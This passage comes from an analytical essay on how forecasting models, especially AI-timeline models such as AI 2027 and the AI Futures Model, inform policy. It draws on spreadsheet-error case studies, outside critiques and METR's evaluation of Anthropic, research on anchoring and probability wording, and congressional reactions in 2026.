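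Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but replied that they had always put more weight on medians. Their published median growth rate was 1.6% when debt was above 90% of GDP and 2.9% when it was just below. When they restored the missing data and kept their weighting, the median for debt above 90% rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Representative Paul Ryan's 2013 US budget plan cited the paper as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth. Herndon and colleagues also name the UK finance minister, George Osborne, and the European Commission's Olli Rehn as politicians who often cited it. But Ryan had proposed deep spending cuts in 2008, and Osborne had proposed a public-sector pay freeze in October 2009, before the paper appeared. The figure gave them a better argument for policies they already wanted, so a correct spreadsheet probably would not have changed their minds.

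An informal adviser who said that growth tends to be somewhat slower in heavily indebted countries would have been closer to the corrected averages, which were 2.2% growth above the 90% debt threshold and 3.2% just below it. That advice would also have given politicians no threshold to cite. But neither the advice nor the corrected spreadsheet shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

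### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 the UK's Department for Transport held a competition for a contract to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. Companies that run British trains usually have little capital of their own, so the department could require a bidder's parent company to provide a standby loan to reduce the risk of collapse. Officials planned to set the size of the loan with a financial model that simulated 500 possible paths for the economy. They would increase the loan until the operator defaulted in no more than 22 of the 500 simulations (4.4%).

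The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes two technical errors. Officials read the model's results, which were in 2010 prices, as if they included future inflation, and so understated the loans needed by nearly 50%. The model also assumed a weaker link between GDP and rail revenue than the guidance to bidders did. With the stronger link, the loans would in some cases have had to be two to three times as large, and the loans officials asked for would have left a default risk of about 30%. The department had built the model for another purpose, and the inquiry found no record of an audit.

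However, a committee of officials set the final loans on June 27 using its own judgment, not the model or the published method. It asked for £190 million from FirstGroup and £40 million from Virgin, the existing operator. According to an internal note, having no loan at all hadn't seemed appropriate for a contract of this size. The Laidlaw inquiry found that the committee had considered factors it should have ignored and had treated the bidders inconsistently. Officials later told the minister that the loan had been calculated to keep the default risk at 4.4%.

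The government announced on August 15 that FirstGroup had won. Virgin challenged the decision in court, and on October 3 the government cancelled the competition. Forster (2012), in *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*, reports that Virgin then received a two-year extension. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more. The National Audit Office, in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), blamed unclear responsibilities and stretched resources as well as inadequate quality checks.

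This case is a poor argument for informal judgment. The model's loan figures were far too small, but the committee replaced them with figures it couldn't justify under its own rules. Correcting the model would not have prevented that. The inquiry took no view on whether FirstGroup would have won if officials had followed the proper process.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the chief investment office of the bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office tracked its risk with a measure called value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty.

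In its report on the loss, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet error that lowered this estimate, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013). To measure changes in default rates and correlations, the spreadsheet subtracted the old value from the new one, then divided the difference by the sum of the two values instead of their average.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum made every relative change half as large as it should have been. Suppose a default rate rises from 2% to 3%. The difference is 1 percentage point and the average is 2.5%, so the correct relative change is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5%, gives 20%. A model that halves changes in this way understates the market's volatility and the portfolio's risk.

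The error weakened a warning that the bank relied on, and those who used the model had a reason not to question a low number. But the error didn't create the position, and nobody can know whether the traders would have cut it if the estimate had been higher. Having no risk figure would not obviously have been better, because managers would then have had to rely on what the traders told them about their own trades.

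### Forecasts written in code

AI timeline models are mostly computer programs, not spreadsheets, but people make mistakes at similar rates in both. Panko reports that programmers get about 2% to 5% of lines wrong at first, and that errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines after several stages of testing. Testing takes about a third of the effort in professional software development. At a rate of 0.2%, a 1,000-line program has an 86% chance of containing at least one error. These rates describe human programmers in the 1990s, so they may not hold for code that AI writes or checks.

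Some spreadsheet mistakes are less likely in code. A program can apply a formula to a whole column by name, so it is harder to leave out the last five rows by accident. But unlike a spreadsheet, a program usually doesn't display its intermediate results unless someone requests them. Running a simulation thousands of times doesn't average out a mistake, because the same mistake affects every run.

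Serious errors may also be harder to notice in an AI forecast. Powell and colleagues suggest that many of the errors they found were harmless because developers had already caught the ones that affected important results. A manager who schedules nurses can spot a badly wrong result because she knows roughly how many the practice needs. Nobody has similar experience with AI automating its own research, so a modeler can compare the forecast date only with intuition. A mistake that moves the date closer to what the modeler expected is likely to go unnoticed. Panko warns that checking whether results look reasonable is a weak test even for ordinary spreadsheets. People who inspect every cell, working alone, still find only about half of the errors.

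How much a mistake matters depends on where it is. In the earlier example, AI needed 38 months to go from a 3-hour time horizon to one work-year, with a doubling time of 4 months. A mistake that halves the present horizon adds one doubling, or 4 months. A mistake that halves the growth rate, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet halved its relative changes, makes each doubling take 8 months and extends the whole forecast to about 75 months. The coding error in the *AI 2027* forecast shifted the median by about 9 months, which is closer to the first case.

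A second person can provide a good check by building a separate model, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model does this to some extent for the AI Futures Model, and their broadly similar results make a large coding error in either less likely. But this check can't catch a bad choice that both models share, and in the debt study the choice of data and weights distorted the result more than the spreadsheet error did.

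An adviser who reasons in words can also forget a factor or count the same evidence twice, and leaves no formula for anyone to inspect. Herndon and colleagues found the five missing countries only because Reinhart and Rogoff gave them the spreadsheet.

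## What can outsiders check when a forecast is published as a model?

When the AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* timelines forecast in April 2025, it released the code and offered to pay readers who found mistakes. Outsiders have since found bugs in that forecast and built a simpler version of its successor model. They have had less success checking the inputs that forecasters chose by judgment, and they can hardly check evidence that AI companies keep private.

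### What a reader found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the forecast, focusing mainly on its growth curve. The forecasters gave a 45% chance that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If so, and if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even without including AI's help with research.

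On this curve, the date barely depends on how capable AI is today, as titotal pointed out. If the milestone requires a horizon of ten work-years, Lifland's median, AI reaches it in 37 months starting from 15 minutes, the figure in the forecast. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, AI reaches it in 45 months. With a steady doubling time, the same change would delay the milestone by more than 13 years.

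The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they expect doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. If AI's horizon turned out to be 7.5 minutes instead of 15, it would first need an extra doubling, which would take 5 months and delay the milestone by as much. This defense of the curve is coherent, but a reader who changed only the horizon in the formula would have seen a delay of less than a month.

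titotal found a bug by running the model backwards. One of its variables is a multiplier that compares the speed of AI research with what it would be without AI's help, so it shouldn't fall below 1. When titotal extended it back to 2022, it came to about 0.6. The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal percentage steps, which made it √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1, at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the steps only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9. This was the coding error that shifted the median by about 9 months. A reader needs no expertise in AI to see that 0.6 is wrong.

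Other faults concerned how the forecasters described their work. They described fitting an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, but the simulation never used that curve. Instead, they had entered their own dates, which the curve had informed. The critic titotal first claimed that they had left this input out of the text entirely, then withdrew the claim after they pointed to a table that listed it. Because both sides could refer to the same documents, they could settle titotal's mistake as easily as the forecasters'.

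A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons didn't come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The forecasters later found that the graph's code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself.

### What the forecasters conceded

The forecasters published their full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in about December 2025. They had paid titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

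| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The model gives impossible research speeds for past years | Accepted, and corrected the bug |
| The graph didn't come from the model | Accepted, with an apology and a revised graph |
| The simulation ignores the RE-Bench curve | Clarified the text, but denied misrepresenting the code |
| The forecast looks more rigorous than it is | Mostly rejected, but added a warning that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" |
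| Shrinking doubling times get too much weight | Rejected; they now thought 45% was too low |
| The model is too complicated for so little data | Rejected; they would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition |

With Lifland's inputs, correcting all the problems titotal and Johnson had found, and a few smaller ones, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. That is 9 months later than in Lifland's May 2025 revision, probably because that revision still contained the multiplier bug. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

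The forecasters said their main conclusion stood, because 30% is still a serious possibility. That is fair if the conclusion was that such an AI might arrive by 2027. But a minister who had taken the model to mean that it would probably arrive by then would have to conclude from the corrected version that it probably wouldn't.

In November 2026 the same forecasters expected an even more capable AI, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the corrected date is less accurate than the one the buggy code produced. Checking the code can show whether a date follows from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

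The most important assumption still rests on judgment. Lifland argues that long tasks draw on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some long tasks should improve at most of them. To test the 10% figure, he estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied. Each doubling came out 7% easier than the last when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. He settled on 8% for the next model. With a first doubling of 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months at 8% and after 13 months at 30%. Outsiders can calculate how much the forecast depends on this choice, but they can't check which percentage is right.

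### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base decisions on models without strong theory or a good fit to past data. He offered no alternative forecast, and advised plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about how long lawyers will be in demand. "Extreme uncertainty" is also hard to act on, because it can imply very different probabilities. The chance that advanced AI arrives within a decade is 1% if it is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, but far higher if we give some weight to what researchers at AI companies expect. Lifland thought that combining intuition with a model was better than using intuition alone.

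A writer who works on AI governance accepted most of titotal's technical points but argued that governments may have no plan that works well for both short and long timelines. If advanced AI is a few years away, officials need to act through the institutions and politicians they have now. If it is 30 years away, they would do better to build expertise. A compromise could work poorly in both cases, and waiting is also a bet on one of the timelines.

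These arguments show that governments need an estimate, but not that it has to come from a simulation. An adviser who said "perhaps within five years" would also have given a minister reason not to ignore AI. The published model's advantage was that outsiders could correct it. Within eight months they had found mistakes whose correction moved the median by more than two years, but they could not have found a 9-month error in Kokotajlo's intuition.

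### Rebuilding the model

A second way to check a model is to build another and compare the results. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, from February 2026, leaves out time horizons and research taste. Kwa also made three assumptions that should make the forecast date later: AI's abilities don't grow ever faster by themselves, AI never automates all of the research, and doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was still late 2032, though a later passage in the same note gives mid-2032.

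In METR's sensitivity analysis of the simpler model, only two inputs had a large effect on this date: how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how much AI must improve to automate more of the work. Both would have to be unfavorable to push the date past 2036. Kwa suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

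The rebuild also made disagreements easier to judge. Kwa let computing power make up for a shortage of researchers slightly more easily than Lifland did. Lifland had rejected that assumption because it would mean that unlimited computing power gave unlimited progress. Kwa replied that the ratio of computing power to labor changes too little over the relevant years for the choice to matter much. Without a model, two advisers who disagreed about whether computing power or talent limits AI research would struggle to discover that their disagreement hardly affected the date.

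Two models that agree can share a mistake, and Kwa took many inputs from earlier timeline models. In Kwa's equations, when AI does a share f of the work, research goes (1 / (1 − f))^α times as fast. At the midpoints of his ranges, f is 37.5% in January 2026 and α is about 0.21. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, f reaches about 56% by November, and research goes about 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 times for that month, which their own model had given less than a 4% chance. If 1.7 is right, both models probably underestimated AI's effect in the same way, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

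### Finding out why a forecast failed

Once events contradict a model, outsiders can replace its inputs with the true values and see which one caused the error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes this check for Cotra's 2020 forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson both assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because software improved much faster than they had assumed. If AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than it had in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

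Readers could have suspected the software progress input from the start, because Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. A blogger, Nostalgebraist, drew attention to this. Cotra also let readers change the inputs. Even so, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's forecast in words. He thought AI would arrive well before 2050, partly because researchers would look for a new approach if the current one was too slow. His conclusion has held up better than her median, although the new approach has not appeared. Readers can therefore partly assess a verbal argument by checking whether its reasons came true, but they can't correct one figure in it and calculate a new date.

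Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out why its forecast was wrong, either. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues tried both new inputs and new equations to explain why their model had predicted so little acceleration. They called the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. The model has 33 parameters and they had one surprising number to explain, so many different changes could make the model match it.

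People who relied on the August model could at least tell how far the result was from its forecast. An adviser who had said that AI would "speed up research somewhat" could claim to have been right whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.7 times. People who relied on judgment were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people inside AI companies had been warning of it for some time. An official who had believed those informal warnings would have been better prepared than one who relied on the model.

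### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The figure of 1.7 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

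The right-hand column below shows AI's estimated contribution, based on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Each entry is the original figure raised to the power 0.8, so METR's 2 becomes 1.7.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |
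| The index, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Anyone can repeat this arithmetic, but only METR and Anthropic can check most of the evidence for the first row. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included Anthropic's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government judging how fast a takeoff might be would want that analysis more than any other evidence.

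METR's agreement with Anthropic reduced the damage from redactions. It let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Readers can't know whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

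Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to argue that progress jumped once, with the company's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

A company's public summary can also differ from what it says privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have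 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The article also reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave the company a financial interest in how the findings looked. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence, so government staff could check it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

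When companies publish internal data, outsiders can use it to test forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecast time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. With a doubling time of 4 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 20 months of progress. But forecasters can't all just add 20 months to their dates, because some had already allowed for the difference between benchmarks and real work by requiring a very long horizon.

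### When there is too much to check

A model can be fully public and still take more work to check than most readers can do. titotal's critique examined only about 300 lines of code, but it took a great deal of spare time and was almost as long as the forecast's own explanation. It appeared two months after a scenario that nearly a million people had visited online. Few officials could do the same work before making a decision, and the AI Futures Model is more complicated.

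Each added parameter makes thorough testing harder. Trying every combination of high and low parameter values takes 256 runs for a model with 8 parameters, but about 8.6 billion for one with 33. Testing the larger model one parameter at a time takes only 66 runs, but it misses cases where two inputs matter much more together than separately, as the excluded data and the weighting did in Reinhart and Rogoff's study.

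Lifland defends complex models by arguing that a forecaster who leaves out a factor still has to judge its effect, and does so by adjusting the final date by intuition, in a way nobody can see. This is a good reason to include factors that might move the date by years, but a weaker one for including the many that barely move it, because each of those gives readers one more thing to check before they reach the few that matter.

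## What do precise numbers do to the people who make policy?

Most officials will see only a date or a percentage from a timeline model, often in a headline, so the model's effect on policy depends on how they react to that number. Psychologists have tested how people respond to numbers and to words like "likely". None of the experiments below used AI forecasts, so they show only what might happen when a minister reads "2027".

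### The pull of a number

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they have already seen. The best-known demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Offering money for accuracy didn't weaken the effect.

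The two anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so the gap between the estimates was about 36% of the gap between the anchors. If the same proportion held for AI dates, officials who first considered whether a milestone would come before or after 2027 would give dates nearly five years earlier than officials who first considered 2040.

The effect has held up in much larger studies. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to about 6,000 people in 36 samples. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, some participants read that it is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet. On all four questions, the two groups' answers differed by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

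Unlike the number on the wheel, the Everest statements were true, so participants had some reason to use them. Officials likewise have some reason to use an AI forecast. One who moves an estimate from 2040 to 2035 after reading a good model's forecast may have learned something. Anchoring does harm when a number shifts officials' estimates more than the evidence behind it justifies, and they can't easily tell when this is happening.

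A number that people merely come across seems to have much less effect. David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2020 that incidental numbers, such as the 97 in a restaurant's name, hardly changed what people expected to pay. Just seeing the title *AI 2027* probably has little effect on a minister, but a minister who has to tell the cabinet whether 2027 is too early is in much the same position as Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers.

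In their 2008 paper, *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy tested whether people's estimates stay closer to an exact starting number than to a round one. In one small experiment, participants read a television's retail price and guessed what it had cost the shop. Their guesses were closer to the retail price when it was exact, such as $4,988, than when it was $5,000. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that people adjust from the starting number in steps, and take smaller steps when the number is exact. They found a similar pattern in Florida house sales, where homes with exact asking prices sold for closer to the asking price, although sellers who choose exact prices may also know the market better.

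On this account, a median of November 2027 would anchor a reader more strongly than "the late 2020s", even if the forecaster meant the same thing by both. But experts may react differently. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect*, published by David Loschelder and colleagues in 2016, reports five negotiation experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs. More exact opening prices influenced the amateurs more. They also influenced the experts more, but only up to a point, after which the effect weakened because the experts took extreme precision as a sign of incompetence. A modeler would distrust a forecast of "November 14, 2027" for the same reason, but a minister who has never seen a timeline model might accept it.

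### Security officials given numbers or words

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested people much closer to government. For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), they surveyed several hundred national security professionals as well as members of the public. Participants read about proposed operations, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see the chances of success and failure either in words or as percentages.

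Friedman and colleagues found that participants who read percentages were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering information first. Opponents of using numbers had long warned of the opposite, that percentages would make a plan look more rigorous than it was and encourage officials to take risks.

When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases. The problem was worst among people who were already poor at estimating. Asking advisers to produce numbers may therefore be riskier than giving ministers numbers to read.

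The result for readers is harder to apply to AI. In a military operation, the cautious choice is usually to hold back. With AI, one senator may think caution means slowing development, while another may think it means staying ahead of China. Waiting for more information is also risky if AI might automate its own research within two years and a testing agency takes three years to set up.

### What words leave out

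In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was alarmed because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

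Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. Their answers, which he recounted in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, ranged from 20% to 80%. The board had argued over the text and thought that it agreed. No attack came, but nobody could score "a serious possibility" because it gave no number. A forecast of 20% would have had a Brier score of 0.04, and a forecast of 80% a score of 0.64.

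Kent proposed a list of phrases with a range of odds for each. The UN's climate panel later adopted a similar scale, on which "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested it in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, published in 2009. They gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each conveyed. Volunteers typically put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above the intended 10%. Giving volunteers the panel's table of definitions didn't solve the problem.

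Printing the range next to the phrase helped, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and colleagues confirmed this in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. A definition at the back of a report apparently does little for readers who already think they know what a familiar word means.

The same misunderstanding can happen with AI forecasts. When the AI Futures Project tried to correct the press, a reader commented that it should follow Kent's approach and use more consistent wording for each level of probability. This would help journalists who don't know the difference between a median and a mode, but Budescu's results suggest that the project would have to keep the numbers beside the words.

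### How much precision is worth keeping

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. The obvious remedy is rounding, so a government might reasonably ask forecasters to use only a few categories. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and four colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, measured how much this would reduce accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament, rounded them into categories like those intelligence agencies use, and scored them again.

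Accuracy fell, even with seven categories. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, because the small distinctions they made tended to be real. Accuracy also fell on harder questions and on events more than a few days away.

The Brier score shows where rounding hurts. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The second term is the error added by rounding. Moving a forecast from 50% to 57% raises the expected score from 0.250 to 0.255, which is 2% worse. Moving one from 3% to 10% adds the same amount to a score of only 0.029, which makes it 17% worse. An official comparing a 1% risk of catastrophe with a 5% risk would see no difference if both were labeled "very unlikely".

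The right amount of rounding depends on the forecaster's record, so one rule for all forecasts would discard useful information from some of them. The tournament's forecasters answered hundreds of questions and learned from the results. Forecasters of an automated coder have had no such feedback, and they are predicting an event unlike any before, so some of the digits in their forecasts may not be worth keeping.

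A forecaster can also keep the number and state the uncertainty around it. Officials often fear that this will make them look ignorant. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants saw a figure for a statistic such as unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying it was uncertain.

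People in the experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty, while "this figure is uncertain" leaves them to guess how large it is. The experiments covered facts about the present, where the ranges were fairly narrow. A forecast range that runs from next year to the 2040s might reduce trust more.

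### The 47% of jobs at risk

One famous number in AI policy comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. With help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They fitted a statistical model to relate those labels to features of the work, such as how much originality or negotiation it involved, and used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 70%.

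The 47% was an estimate of what machines might be able to do, not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on wages, laws and whether companies want the machines. Frey and Osborne left the period open but thought it could be a decade or two. Many people who repeated the figure left out these qualifications.

Governments adopted both the number and the method. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used the same approach in a 2015 speech to suggest that automation could put up to 15 million British jobs at risk. In early 2016, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to calculate that 83% of US jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation.

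The same year, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the US figure much lower, at 9%, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They kept the 70% threshold but used a survey of what individual workers did, because people with the same job title may do quite different work.

This matters a great deal when a threshold determines which workers count as high-risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average automation probability of 72%, and a calculation by occupation counts all 100 as high-risk. If the survey shows that 40 of them have a probability of 84% and the other 60 have one of 64%, the average is still 72%, but only 40 workers are above the threshold. A headline figure can therefore fall by more than half without anyone becoming more optimistic about the technology.

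In December 2016 the White House published another report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which gave both 9% and 47%. It recommended more education and training and a stronger safety net for people who lost their jobs. The administration already favored these policies, and they made sense under either estimate. The 47% figure helped put automation on the agenda, but it is hard to name a decision that the 9% figure would have reversed.

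US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2024. This is evidence against reading the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment within ten years, but not against Frey and Osborne's actual claim. The model's probabilities for single occupations are more revealing. It gave accountants and auditors 94%, and their number grew from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million over the next decade. It gave application software developers 4%. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) said that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies still employ developers, but the model had placed their work among the tasks machines were least likely to take over.

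Informal advice at the time ranged from very good to very bad. In his 2015 essay *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the economist David Autor argued that commentators overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how machines make the remaining human work more valuable. His advice would have served a labor minister well for the next ten years. In March 2017, however, US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that AI taking American jobs was 50 or 100 years away and not on his radar screen. Mnuchin used no model, and he erred in the opposite direction from readers of the 47% estimate.

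### The year in the title

A title can itself act as a forecast. When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median forecast for AI that matches top experts was 2027. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, but the scenario came out in April with 2027 still in the title. Lifland's median was 2031.

The team was open about this. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". The co-author explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. But far more people see a title than read a launch post. When Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*), the *New York Times* headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

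On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publishing *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a notice near the top. They explained that they didn't know exactly when such AI would arrive, that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Newspapers still misreported the forecast in January 2026.

Some of the same newspapers also misread the website for the team's new model. The site opened with a forecast based on Lifland's inputs, which four newspapers attributed to Kokotajlo, according to the AI Futures Project. The site explained whose inputs they were, but the journalists, like the volunteers who ignored the climate panel's definitions, took the most visible number and skipped the explanation. The team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

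A vaguer title probably would not have served officials better. "AI Soon" would have misled nobody about the median, but it would probably have had far fewer readers. By November 2026, the group's forecast had returned to 2027, so a minister who had misread the title as a firm prediction would have been closer to the group's view at that point than one who had carefully noted the earlier medians. That was luck, because the forecast could easily have moved further from 2027 instead.

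The best evidence that a senior official read the scenario comes from Vice President JD Vance. In a May 2025 podcast interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, he told Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't give its title, but Kokotajlo had been Douthat's previous guest.

We can learn less from the interview about how the scenario affected Vance's thinking. He agreed that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change, at least for the economy, whereas he might have expected rapid change if the scenario's date had anchored him. He compared AI to cash machines, which he said had left the US with more bank tellers than before. He worried more about teenagers who talk to chatbots, and about cybersecurity. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know,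 because China might not pause too.

*AI 2027* has one ending in which the US and China race and one in which development slows, so the scenario could have influenced this answer. But many American politicians were saying the same about China before the scenario existed. To tell whether it influenced Vance, we would need to know his views from before he read it.

### Congress in September 2026

Two warnings reached politicians in the autumn of 2026, and the more influential one did not come from a model. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Current employees publicly agreed, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Another colleague put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, but this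 was an elicited probability, based on one person's judgment.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their proposals varied, and some predated the warnings.

| Proposal | When it appeared | Connection with the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| A human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems (Lieu and Moran) | Earlier | Lieu pressed for it harder afterwards |
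| A federal program to test advanced AI (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Earlier | Their letter asking for a vote cites hacking by AI agents |
| A select committee on AI (Gallego) | Within days | Came in the wave of responses |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Announced within days, published September 23 | Came in the wave of responses |
| Liability for reckless design or use of AI agents (Hawley) | September 29 | Hawley's stated concern was hacking |

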